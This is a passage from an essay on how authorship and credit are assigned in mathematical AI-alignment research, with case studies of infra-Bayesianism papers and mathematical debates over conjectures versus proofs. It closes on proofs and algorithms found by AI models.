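Because most programs leave authorship to the people on a project, the papers are the best evidence of how theorists credit each other. Kosoy and her collaborators wrote most of the few relevant papers. Her string machines paper with Cataltepe is a rare case in which the coauthors identify themselves as a mentor and a MATS scholar. Most of the others are by long-term colleagues or people whose working relationship isn't public, but these coauthors also had to decide how to record who had an idea and who made it work.

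### The infra-Bayesianism sequence

The most informative credit note is in the series of forum posts in which Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020. In the opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel writes that Kosoy "originated almost all of the ideas and theorems", while Appel typed everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches. Appel also calls the series a true joint effort that would not exist without both of them, and thanks three other people for comments or editing.

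Kosoy supplied the definitions, the statements and presumably the proof sketches, and Appel supplied the full proofs and the write-up, which is close to the usual division between a mentor and a scholar. Appel wrote the note, which makes it more believable than if Kosoy had written it, because people have little reason to understate their own share.

Writing up the theory contributed somewhat more than "fleshed out the proof sketches" suggests. Appel had planned a short post to bring together Kosoy's scattered writing on "incomplete models", an earlier version of the idea. When the two of them worked through the details, the mathematics failed. Kosoy then found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post turned into five months of work.

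One central definition is hard to assign even with the note. It concerns what an agent should remember when it updates its beliefs, and Appel explains it with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward, but it doesn't know which of two sets of rules applies:

- Under the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- Under the second, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

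Saying "tails" is clearly right after the coin lands tails. After heads, each answer earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other, so the worst case is 0 either way and the agent has no reason to prefer either answer.

Before the flip, though, planning to say "tails" after heads has the better worst case. Its expected payoff is 0.5 under the first rules and 0.75 under the second, compared with 1 and 0.25 for planning to say "heads". To stick to the "tails" plan after seeing heads, the agent has to remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesianism therefore attaches a number for those earnings to each member of the agent's set of beliefs.

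Appel says "we" did this part of the work, after the two of them could find no good way to update a plain set of environments. The extra number could be Kosoy's idea, like "almost" all the others, or it could be one of the exceptions. A more careful note could have settled this, if the authors knew whose idea it was.

The write-up has also become outdated faster than the ideas. A later notice on the post says that the notation is obsolete and recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers, although some of the post's results appear nowhere else. Appel has since started a textbook to explain the theory from scratch. A scholar credited mainly with exposition risks having that contribution superseded in the same way, since someone else can later write a better explanation.

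### A scholar, a mentor and an earlier post

The string machines paper has no note about who did what, but its citations partly show this. In the introduction, Cataltepe and Kosoy write that they formalize and expand definitions sketched in a forum post, which Kosoy had published in March 2023, before the project began. Readers can compare the two texts to see what the collaboration added.

Learning algorithms that use automata as hypotheses often take longer the more states the automaton has, but the number of states can greatly exaggerate how complicated something is. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string belongs to n simple languages at once may need exponentially many states, although a list of the n separate automata grows only in proportion to n. String machines are meant to keep the short description by connecting automata together and even letting some of them build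 and run others.

Cataltepe and Kosoy add a way to measure what this costs. They give each operation a degree, a number that adds up as operations are chained, and use it to limit how large the data can become. Suppose N machines run one after another, and each can either add a moderate amount to its input or multiply it by at most some constant c. The total stays polynomial in N if the multiplications happen only about log N times, because

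c^(log N) = N^(log c),

which is a fixed power of N. If every machine multiplied its input, the factor would be c^N, and the running time would grow exponentially.

They also leave a conjecture for others to settle. They believe that string machines with finitely many states can recognize only regular languages (those an ordinary finite automaton can recognize), unless the string machines can run machines they have built themselves. They outline a proof and explain which step they still only hope will work. Because the conjecture is in print, whoever settles it can cite it.

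The paper doesn't state whose idea the degrees were. The forum post confirms that Kosoy supplied the original definitions. Readers will guess that Cataltepe did the rest, because the footnotes identify the scholar and the mentor, but nothing public confirms this. Kosoy commented in detail on her scholars' drafts, and a definition could easily have come from those comments.

### "First author" on an alphabetical paper

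Five years after the sequence, Appel and Kosoy published a long paper at COLT, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). They had by then worked together for years, so they wrote it as established colleagues, not as a scholar and a program mentor. The paper lists them alphabetically and thanks only their funders. Appel's affiliation is the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and Kosoy's is the Technion, an Israeli university.

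Kosoy's 2025 forum announcement, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, begins by stating that Diffractor (Appel) is the first author. She presumably meant that Appel had done more of the work, since alphabetical order would have put Appel first anyway. Forum readers might otherwise have assumed that Kosoy had done more, because the agenda is hers. The COLT proceedings, however, list Appel and Kosoy in alphabetical order with no comment.

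The paper is about an agent that makes the same kind of decision many times without a complete description of its surroundings. One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements fairly well, but not what the people around it will do. As usual in infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis therefore allows a set of distributions, in this case one set for every action. Let V be the best reward per round that the agent could guarantee itself if it knew the true hypothesis. Its regret after T rounds is

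T × V − (the total reward it can expect to collect).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per round shrinks toward zero, and the agent has learned.

Whether this is possible depends mainly on what they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, adapted from work by Dylan Foster and colleagues. It roughly measures how much reward the agent may still be losing when the remaining hypotheses differ from its predictions by no more than a small distance ε. With a good prediction method, ε shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and regret is at most about T times the coefficient. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, regret is therefore at most about T × 1/√T = √T. If it is proportional to √ε, regret is at most about T^(3/4).

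Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, the amount of regret that is unavoidable. It does not always match the upper bound, and in the √ε case it is only √T. But where good prediction is possible, the two bounds are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret of T^p for some p below 1.

The predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep getting richer. No bettor can have more than the total, so the odds eventually have to agree with the hypothesis. Another bettor makes money whenever the market's predicted reward is too high, which stops the agent from being too optimistic.

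For one family of problems, the new result improves on a regret bound that Kosoy had published earlier. The earlier bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions in the hypothesis space, while the new one grows in proportion to that number. With 100 dimensions, that factor falls from 10,000 to 100. Readers can measure what the collaboration added to Kosoy's previous work, but the only indication of Appel's share of the improvement is the phrase "first author" in a forum post.

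The announcement suggests that Appel's role had grown since the 2020 note. It is weaker evidence than the note, though, because "first author" could mean that Appel found the new coefficient, did most of a very long proof, or both.

### An unusually precise note about AI

The algorithm that Appel and Kosoy analyzed can be far too slow to run. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a version of the problem that a learner can solve in polynomial time. They also showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. As before, Kosoy had introduced the framework.

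Both authors belong to CORAL, and Kosoy is also at the Technion. They are listed alphabetically, and an asterisk marks Vinayak Pathak as the corresponding author. They do not explain how they divided the work.

They do explain what AI contributed. According to their disclosure, the authors did most of the work of proving the hardness results and a regret bound of about T^(2/3), and GPT helped find relevant literature. They then gave their accumulated notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to about √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do better than √T in general, so the model produced the best possible bound and the final form of the paper's main theorem.

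The improvement is easy to describe. In the first algorithm, the learner repeats one action for a block of n rounds and then checks whether the average outcome fits its current beliefs. A block that corrects those beliefs may cost as much as n, but there are only about log n such blocks. The others, about T/n of them, cost around √n each. Ignoring the logarithm, the total is

n + (T/n) × √n = n + T/√n,

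and choosing n = T^(2/3) brings it down to about T^(2/3). In the second algorithm, the learner checks after every round and ends the block as soon as enough contrary evidence has built up. Mistakes then cost much less, and the total falls to about √T.

A person who had made that change would have had a good claim to first place on a paper that listed authors by contribution. The disclosure is also a reasonable answer to the AMS's view that it is often meaningless to ask who contributed which idea. The authors needed only a few sentences to say which results they had mostly proved themselves and which bound the model had improved. This was probably easier to do for a model than for a colleague, because a conversation with a model leaves a transcript and a model doesn't need credit to get a job. As a result, readers know more about GPT-6 Astra's share of the paper than about Pathak's.

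Language models also did some of the writing, all of which had been Appel's job in 2020. Kosoy and Pathak describe the main text as largely human-written, but models drafted the proofs in the appendix from the authors' notes, over many rounds of feedback. If scholars delegate proof drafting to models, a credit note like Appel's would give them less credit, so they would have more reason to record any ideas of their own.

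### Fourteen first authors and a mentor

A much larger team wrote a joint paper through SPAR. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems. A footnote lists fourteen of the fifteen authors as equal co-first authors, in alphabetical order, and Paul Rapoport as the mentor. Rapoport is the corresponding author and is named last, outside the alphabetical order.

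This arrangement lists authors alphabetically, as in mathematics, but puts the supervisor last, as in machine learning. The footnote lets readers from either field interpret the order correctly. Readers cannot reliably identify the mentor on other papers by looking for the corresponding author, because that role belongs to the mentor on this paper but to the author who did not introduce the framework on Kosoy and Pathak's.

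Fourteen people rarely do equal amounts of work, so the footnote is better read as a decision not to measure each person's share. Yet much of this project would have been easy to divide into separate contributions. In one experiment, an agent chooses between two levers, and in some worlds, the dangerous ones, the lever with the higher reward occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. When nearly all the worlds were dangerous but an ordinary Bayesian agent began by assuming that nearly all were safe, it suffered the large loss in about 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. One person could have designed that test, another could have written the agent, and a third could have run the comparison, but an employer has no way to tell which of the fourteen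 did any of these things.

Kosoy and Appel, who originated the theory, are not among the authors. Aryal and colleagues credit them through citations, which is normal when people apply someone else's published framework. But the citations omit the 2020 credit note, in which Appel said that nearly all the theorems were Kosoy's. The reference list attributes the introduction to "Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy" and *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the post that sets out the mathematics, to Alexander Appel alone. A reader could easily take Diffractor and Appel for two people. The citation for the mathematics leaves out the person with most of the ideas because she did not write the post, which is the reverse of the common worry that a mentor's name will overshadow the scholar's.

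### Three papers from other agendas

John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds with different internal concepts can understand each other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) does not follow the mathematical custom of listing authors alphabetically, and it gives no reason for the order. They thank only two funders, and they link to their profiles on the forum LessWrong where most authors name a university. Most readers will probably conclude that Wentworth did more of the work, though some may assume that Lorell was the supervisor because his name comes last.

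In their main theorem, the definitions matter more than the proof. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each uses some hidden variable to explain how the observations are connected. For two distant parts of a gas, the hidden variable could be the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the details of one part don't help predict the other, and measuring either part alone is enough to find the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. They prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her variable from Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

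One direction of the proof takes only a few lines. Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, because either one trivially accounts for the connection between them. If Alice's variable has to be computable from anything Bob might use, it has to be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. That is the second condition, and the setup already requires the first. The hard part was finding the right two conditions, and there is no note on who proposed them. A note on who wrote down this proof would be much less informative.

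Factored space models represent cause and effect when some quantities are exact functions of others, as the temperature of a gas is a function of the energy of its particles. The usual diagrams of arrows between variables can't represent all the independence relations in such cases. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, instead describe each outcome as a combination of separate sources of randomness. A variable's history is the smallest set of sources that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no source.

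Two coin flips show how structural independence differs from ordinary statistical independence. A third variable records whether the coins landed differently. If both coins are fair, the first coin gives no information about the third variable, so the two are statistically independent. If the second coin is slightly biased, they are not. They are not structurally independent in either case, because both depend on the first flip. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every possible bias of the underlying sources. A version of the theorem also covers conditional independence.

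The paper has six authors and marks three of them, Scott Garrabrant, Magdalena Wache and Matthias Mayer, as equal contributors. All three list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, as an affiliation. Wache also lists the organization behind PIBBSS, but nothing in the byline shows who was a mentor or a scholar. Garrabrant is listed first. Holger Dell, who would be first alphabetically, is last, which a machine learning researcher would take as a sign that Dell led the project. The paper reframes Garrabrant's earlier theory of finite factored sets.

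"Equal contribution" therefore describes the work on the paper, but not necessarily the work on the theory. A mentor and scholar could use the same statement. The scholar would get full credit for the new work, and a citation to the mentor's earlier publication would show where the framework came from. This works only if the mentor has already published the framework. If the definitions were still in private notes, the statement would either leave out the mentor's earlier work or include it in the mentor's equal share.

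Garrabrant is also first on a 2017 paper about logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The other authors, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, are listed alphabetically. Four names would fall into that order by chance only once in 24 times, so this looks like the compromise that Erez and colleagues used at COLT. Appel and Kosoy cite the paper as one inspiration for their betting market. In the announcement, Kosoy calls the theory "Garrabrant induction", which gives Garrabrant more credit than first place on the paper does.

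### What the examples have in common

| Work | Order of names | Earlier work it builds on | What the authors explain about roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffractor's sequence with Kosoy | Alphabetical, under either of Appel's names | Kosoy's posts on incomplete models | Kosoy had nearly all the ideas and theorems; Appel completed the proofs and wrote the posts |
| Cataltepe and Kosoy | Alphabetical | Kosoy's 2023 forum post | Who was the scholar and who was the mentor |
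| Appel and Kosoy | Alphabetical | Kosoy's earlier bound; Foster and colleagues' coefficient | Appel is first author, in the announcement only |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Alphabetical | Kosoy's framework for robust bandits | What AI did, but not how the two people divided the work |
| Aryal and colleagues | Alphabetical, with the mentor last | Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism | Fourteen equal first authors and one mentor |
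| Wentworth and Lorell | Not alphabetical | No earlier paper by either author cited | Nothing |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Not alphabetical | Garrabrant's finite factored sets | Three of the six contributed equally |

Kosoy's name is on four of these works, all signed in alphabetical order. Four pairs of names would all fall in that order by chance only once in 16 times. On three of the works she also comes last, where a machine learning supervisor would be, so those three fit either custom. Her paper with Pathak builds on her framework, so a team that put the senior person last would probably have signed it as Pathak and Kosoy. It is signed Kosoy and Pathak, which makes alphabetical order the likelier rule for all four.

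When a paper lists names alphabetically, information about who contributed what is nearly always somewhere else, such as in a footnote, a citation or a forum post. Some of it is easy to lose. A footnote stays with the paper, but Kosoy's remark about Appel does not, and later citations already omit Appel's remark about Kosoy.

These examples can't show how common any practice is. Apart from the factored space paper, whose mark of equal contribution covers only half its authors, there are six works, and only one separates one named person's ideas from another's proofs. Even if the six were a random sample of joint theory papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. They are not a random sample, because five concern infra-Bayesianism or another part of Kosoy's agenda and only two come from a training program. Joint papers also leave out projects in which the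 scholar published alone or nobody published. A mentor and a scholar who disagreed badly about credit are probably less likely than most to have produced a joint paper.

The examples are more useful as precedents. A scholar who wants a paper to include a sentence or two about who did what can point out that Appel wrote such a statement in 2020 and was still publishing with Kosoy five years later.

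## Does supplying the conjecture make the mentor an author?

In 2020, Appel credited Kosoy with nearly all the ideas and theorems of infra-Bayesianism, and both signed the posts. But Kosoy had contributed much more than a conjecture. Authorship is harder to decide when a mentor supplies one precise statement and leaves the proof to the scholar. Many mathematicians would make the scholar the sole author and cite the mentor for the conjecture, or name it after the mentor. Others think that finding the right statement is part of finding the proof, so both should be authors. In machine learning, the mentor would usually be listed last for having set and supervised the project. All three views are defensible, and the right answer for a particular paper depends a lot on whether the conjecture was public before the scholar started.

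### Should whoever proves it sign alone?

The best argument for this is about incentives. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn separate the speculative stage of mathematics, which produces conjectures and outlines of arguments, from the stage that produces proofs. They point out that mathematicians don't give credit twice for the same result. If a theorist has already claimed a theorem on the strength of an outline, whoever then proves it gets little credit for a lot of difficult work. Capable people stay away, and nobody can safely build on the claim. Jaffe and Quinn call this a dead area. In their account, algebraic topology was one for 15 or 20 years after 1895, because Poincaré's founding paper claimed too much with too little proof.

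Their remedy is for the theorist to present the statement as a conjecture. They think someone gains far more from "verifying a conjecture of X" than from supplying the missing details of X's theorem. A scholar who expects credit only for details has good reason to pick another problem.

Mathematicians already credit a well-known conjecture to the person who posed it and the proof to the people who found it. The equation x² − dy² = −1 has whole-number solutions for only some values of d, and Stevenhagen conjectured how often it does. Koymans and Pagano published a proof in 2025 without him as a coauthor, and Ellenberg (2026), in *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics*, counts it among the main advances in the area.

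Jaffe and Quinn reserve "a major share" of the credit, but not all of it, for the rigorous work, and they expect a theorist without a complete proof to share the rest. A paper that names both people as authors could satisfy that.

Several mathematicians thought that even this undervalued conjectures. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Atiyah argues that credit depends on how the ideas in the conjecture compare with those in the proof. He gives the example of Hodge, whose proof in the theory of harmonic forms was faulty because he didn't understand the analysis well enough. Better analysts supplied correct proofs, but Hodge kept the credit. In the same collection, the physicist Daniel Friedan wrote that rigorous work already earns substantial credit if it refutes an idea, or if the proof is especially hard or contains fruitful ideas of its own. He wrote that pedestrian proofs get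 only a little recognition, and he doubted that they should get more.

By that standard, a scholar who proves a mentor's conjecture has strong grounds for sole authorship if they had to invent a method, but rather weak grounds if routine methods were enough.

### Is finding the statement part of finding the proof?

Jaffe and Quinn had criticized William Thurston, among others, for announcing a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces and never publishing the full proof. His reply is now the standard text for arguing that contributions other than proofs should count. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote it often forget that he was defending his own work.

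In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston says that the popular picture of mathematicians, who take some definitions, state theorems about them and look for proofs, doesn't explain where the questions come from. He thinks that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, and that a good definition can help a great deal with that. The word "group", for example, replaced a long technical phrase and made the idea easier to grasp. He also thinks that the emphasis on "theorem-credits" slows mathematics down. He compares it to soccer, where only one or two people score in a typical game, but nobody judges the other players only by whether they scored.

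This fits alignment theory well. Wentworth and Lorell proved one direction of their theorem on natural latents in only a few lines, once they had the right two conditions. If a mentor had found those conditions and a scholar had written those lines, a paper listing only the scholar as author would badly mislead its readers. The statement may also change while someone is trying to prove it, which can make it impossible to separate the work of formulating it from the work of proving it.

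Thurston's own career suggests the opposite answer about who should sign. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject and advise each other to keep out because he was "cleaning it out". He had assumed that people wanted answers, but he came to think that they wanted to understand things for themselves and needed credit for theorems of their own.

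When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he instead sent notes to about 1,200 people, explained his definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs of theorems he knew how to prove. He writes that this "left room for many other people to pick up credit". He adds that turning a research direction over to students means really letting go of it.

So the best-known defender of definitions chose to let other people publish the theorems under their own names. He was secure enough to do this, and says he didn't feel a strong need for more credits. A mentor whose next grant may depend on publications is less able to give up authorship.

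Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded, and they complain in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising", meaning honesty about what an author has and hasn't proved. Their complaint applies to bylines too, because even if the mentor and the junior researcher are both listed as authors on the grounds that the statement matters as much as the proof, readers still need to know which of them proved it.

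Dividing the work too sharply also has a practical drawback. Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics who replied to Jaffe and Quinn alongside Atiyah, worried about letting good mathematicians publish speculation without trying their hardest to prove it. He thought that, at the highest level, hardly anyone is more likely to find the proof than the person who had the idea. A mentor who passes on every conjecture untested may be giving scholars some that the mentor could have proved or refuted in an afternoon.

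### Should the supervisor sign last?

Sometimes a result is possible only with good supervision. The research taste that Nanda describes can keep a scholar from spending a whole program on a problem that is trivial or out of reach.

Outside mathematics, such a mentor can qualify as an author fairly easily under the usual rules. The American Physical Society (APS) includes anyone who contributed significantly to the "concept, design, execution, interpretation, or writeup" of a study. A mentor who formulated the conjecture has contributed the concept. The Council of Science Editors cites a similar recommendation by McNutt and colleagues, under which someone who contributed substantially to the conception qualifies if they also approve the submitted version and accept personal accountability for their own part. Unlike the ICMJE's criteria, this recommendation doesn't require them to have written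 or revised the text.

Listing the mentor last does the scholar little harm where readers know the convention, and the mentor's name may even help. Readers who have never heard of the scholar can see that someone experienced endorses the definitions.

The custom grants authorship for holding a role, which is a problem in mathematics because one role can cover an enormous amount of other people's work. Jaffe and Quinn describe how Daniel Gorenstein developed and coordinated the program to classify the finite simple groups, assigning parts of the problem to an informal team. They estimate that the resulting proof takes up about 15,000 journal pages. If the leader of a program always signed last, Gorenstein would have been an author of most of those pages.

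### What the AMS guidelines require

The closest thing to a general rule in mathematics is the American Mathematical Society's (2005) ethical guidelines, last revised in 2022. Under these guidelines, every author of a paper "must have made a significant contribution to its content", and everyone who has made such a contribution must get the chance to be an author. A mentor who only organized the project therefore shouldn't be listed as an author, and a scholar can't leave out a mentor who supplied something substantial.

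The guidelines don't specify whether a conjecture counts as content. An unpublished conjecture very often should. Suppose a paper's main theorem is, word for word, a statement the mentor wrote on a whiteboard in the first week. The statement is first published in that paper, so the mentor has contributed part of what is new in it. If the mentor had published the conjecture two years earlier, only the proof would be new, and a citation would be enough credit for the conjecture.

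Mathematicians disagree about how literally to take the test. In *Compiling ethical standards for coauthorship across academic fields and regions*, a discussion on Academia Stack Exchange, Michael Zieve called the wording too narrow. He thinks collaborators have an implied contract in which they share their ideas freely and spend time on the problem, and in return all of them become authors, even if some of their ideas don't end up in the paper. Another participant wrote that if two people nearly reach a result together and one of them then has the last crucial insight, it would be hard to say that the other made no significant contribution.

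A mentor who discusses the proof every week and suggests things to try has a good claim to authorship under Zieve's contract, even if none of the suggestions worked. A mentor who supplies a conjecture and then takes no further part lacks that claim and has to rely on the conjecture alone.

The guidelines require that the mentor be offered authorship, but the mentor may decline. The Society says it cannot enforce the guidelines, although it will not knowingly publish anything that violates the rule on authorship.

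### When nobody has written the conjecture down

Under the same guidelines, mathematicians should credit unpublished material. Knowingly presenting another person's discovery as one's own is plagiarism, even if the discoverer only mentioned it aloud. A scholar who proves a conjecture shared privately and hides its source has therefore broken the rules, but a reader has no way to find out.

The history of the modularity conjecture shows how long an argument over an unwritten statement can last. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, in this case with rational numbers for a and b. A modular form is a function on half of the complex plane with a great deal of symmetry. There are recipes for turning either of them into an infinite series of the form

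a₁/1^s + a₂/2^s + a₃/3^s + …,

and the conjecture is that every series that comes from such a curve also comes from a modular form. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved enough of it in the 1990s to settle Fermat's Last Theorem. Breuil, Conrad, Diamond and Taylor published a proof of the whole conjecture in 2001.

The people who found the proofs signed them. The quarrel was over whose name the conjecture should carry, and Harris (2023), in *Virtues of Priority*, sets out the case for each of three mathematicians:

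- Yutaka Taniyama included a version in a list of 36 problems that circulated at a conference in Japan in 1955. It was wrong as he stated it. He relied on a theorem that applies only when a number called the conductor is 1, which never happens for these curves.
- Goro Shimura stated a better version to André Weil and Jean-Pierre Serre, most likely in 1964. He also proved a result in the opposite direction, that certain modular forms give rise to elliptic curves. He never published any version of the conjecture.
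- Weil came very close to stating it on the last page of a paper in 1967, but left the question to interested readers as an exercise. He added that the conductor of a curve determines which modular forms to look at, and this made the conjecture possible to check. Serre tried a few examples and was convinced within hours.

Weil's paper cited one of Shimura's results but mentioned neither the conversation nor Taniyama's problems. For nearly 20 years, many number theorists named the central idea after Weil alone. Mazur (1991) attributed the conjecture to "Shimura, Taniyama and Weil?", with the question mark. In 1995 Serge Lang published the case for Shimura, after working out who had said what to whom three decades earlier. Harris doesn't think dates can settle the matter. The answer depends on whether one most values Taniyama's imaginative leap, Shimura's part in changing how others thought,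 or Weil's precision.

Harris also gives Taniyama more credit for a flawed conjecture with a good reason behind it than he would have given him for the correct statement with no reasons, though he admits that something about this feels wrong. His view fits how mentors work, because a mentor's guess is worth much less to a scholar without an explanation of why it ought to be true.

A mentor with a private conjecture is in roughly Shimura's position, and a scholar who turns a loose statement into one that people can test has done something like what Weil did. Shimura was a famous mathematician, and Lang was willing to do detective work on his behalf 30 years later. Most mentors and scholars can't count on that. (Missing records don't always lead to a fight. Kenkichi Iwasawa found essentially the same method as John Tate's celebrated thesis slightly earlier and never published it, and Harris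 knows of no dispute about it.)

Private claims to have a proof can do harm too. In 1973 Dobrushin and Minlos announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe had been trying to establish. When no proof had appeared two years later, he and his colleagues Glimm and Spencer went back to work on it and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement. For this reason, the AMS asks people to publish the details of announced results without unreasonable delay. A mentor who tells scholars that a theorem is "basically done" but never writes it down can likewise keep them from working on it.

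Mentors can avoid much of this by posting the conjecture before the project starts. The scholar can then cite the post as the source of the idea and be the sole author without hiding anything. If the conjecture stays private, the scholar has to either list the mentor as an author or acknowledge them. An acknowledgment that includes exactly what the mentor conjectured is the better record, because a byline shows only that the mentor contributed something.

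### One invented project in five versions

Suppose that Abbott, the invented mentor from before, studies an agent that judges every choice by its worst outcome. Abbott has published nothing about this agent, but conjectures that it never gains by flipping a coin to decide, as long as its surroundings can react to how the coin lands. Novak, the invented scholar, works on the proof, which is short enough to give here, but imagine that it took five months.

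Let w(A) be the worst outcome of option A and w(B) the worst outcome of option B. If the agent flips a coin between them, its surroundings can respond to either choice with the worst outcome for that choice. On average the agent is guaranteed only

½ × w(A) + ½ × w(B).

An average of two numbers is never more than the larger of them, and the agent could have guaranteed itself the larger one by choosing that option outright.

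The conjecture is false without the condition about reacting. Suppose somebody hides a prize in one of two boxes before the agent chooses. Always opening the left box guarantees nothing, because the prize may be in the right one, but opening a box at random wins half the time wherever the prize is.

The table gives the byline that each view would produce in five versions of the project. The middle column lists joint authors alphabetically.

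| What happens | The prover signs | The right statement counts too | The supervisor signs last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak proves Abbott's bare conjecture | Novak | Abbott and Novak | Novak and Abbott |
| Novak completes Abbott's proof sketch | Novak | Abbott and Novak | Novak and Abbott |
| Abbott forgets the condition, and Novak refutes the conjecture | Novak | Novak | Novak and Abbott |
| Abbott forgets the condition, and Novak adds it and proves the result | Novak | Abbott and Novak | Novak and Abbott |
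| Novak writes up Abbott's complete argument | Abbott | Abbott | Novak and Abbott |

If Abbott contributed only the conjecture, the AMS test favors listing both Abbott and Novak as authors, because Abbott had shared it only privately. If Abbott had already posted it, Novak could reasonably be the sole author and cite the post.

The proof sketch is the most awkward case for the view that the prover should sign alone. Suppose Abbott's sketch said to compare the average with the larger of the two worst outcomes, which is the only idea in the proof. Jaffe and Quinn would still reserve a major share of the credit for Novak, since an outline is not a proof, but Abbott should certainly be offered authorship. This would hold even if the conjecture were already public, unless the sketch was public too.

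When Novak refutes the conjecture, Novak has found both the correct statement, that coin flips can help, and the boxes that prove it. Friedan would give this substantial credit. Abbott could reply that somebody had to ask the question, and that the definition of the agent survives. If that definition is new and the paper needs it, the reply is fair, and listing both Abbott and Novak as authors would be defensible.

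Novak does the most when the conjecture needs repair, since a mentor would normally supply the missing condition. Abbott, like Taniyama, contributes a wrong but useful statement. Alphabetical order doesn't show these contributions, because the byline is also "Abbott and Novak" for the bare conjecture, where Novak supplied no part of the statement.

If Abbott has the whole argument, Novak has contributed exposition, which most mathematicians would credit in the acknowledgments. That can be unfair, because working out the details can be hard. Readers of Thurston's notes told him that their seminar had needed three weeks to do this for one section. A scholar who does that much work on a mentor's "complete" argument has probably found gaps in it, and the project then belongs in the row for proof sketches.

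The last column is the same for all five versions. A hiring manager who reads "Novak and Abbott" by the usual machine learning convention will credit Novak with most of the work, even in the version where Novak proved nothing.

### When a model finds the proof

AI models can now do the part of the work that would normally make someone an author. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) is the clearest record of how people have handled this. 3SUM asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, asks for the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and under two standard hypotheses, no algorithm could lower those exponents. The paper lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

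The main idea is a way to compute only part of a matrix product. Multiply an N × D matrix by a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N, and suppose that only N²/√D of the N² entries matter. Computing those one at a time takes about D steps each, or

(N²/√D) × D = N²√D

in all. Computing the whole product takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm follows a known method for the whole product but skips every operation that serves only unwanted entries, which cuts the total to about N²/D^0.063. Other researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into problems of this kind, mainly as evidence that such problems were hard.

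Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams are the only authors. They state in the abstract that Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm, and that they then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it. According to a note at the end, an Anthropic employee, whom they don't name, was using an internal research model to investigate open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it found this algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic shared the result with the two authors in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

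They also say that the central algorithm is essentially the one they received, with a different presentation and different numerical parameters. They replaced one of the model's steps with known results and derived a version that answers queries about single entries on demand. Claude helped write the paper, make the figures and check details. After they finished, an internal Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The authors take full responsibility for the paper.

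No person had a mentor's claim to this theorem. The employee had set a different task, and the two hypotheses were public, so Alman and Vassilevska Williams could cite the sources of those hypotheses, which include earlier work by Vassilevska Williams. The case is closest to the version in which Novak writes up Abbott's complete argument, although Alman and Vassilevska Williams added a good deal more than a write-up. If a human colleague had found the algorithm, the AMS rule would have entitled them to an offer of authorship.

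Later citations omit most of this. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), which builds on the result, lists the paper in its references under the two human names. A reader who reads only the reference list won't learn that a model was involved.

Google DeepMind's proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, posted at the start of December 2026, is an example where the conjecture was already famous. In some number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers, a number can have more than one factorization into primes, and the class group measures how badly uniqueness fails. In the early 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what these groups look like on average. For one family of number systems, they predicted that the part of the group connected with the prime 5 has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding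 fact for the prime 3 in 1971, and the DeepMind paper proves the prediction for 5.

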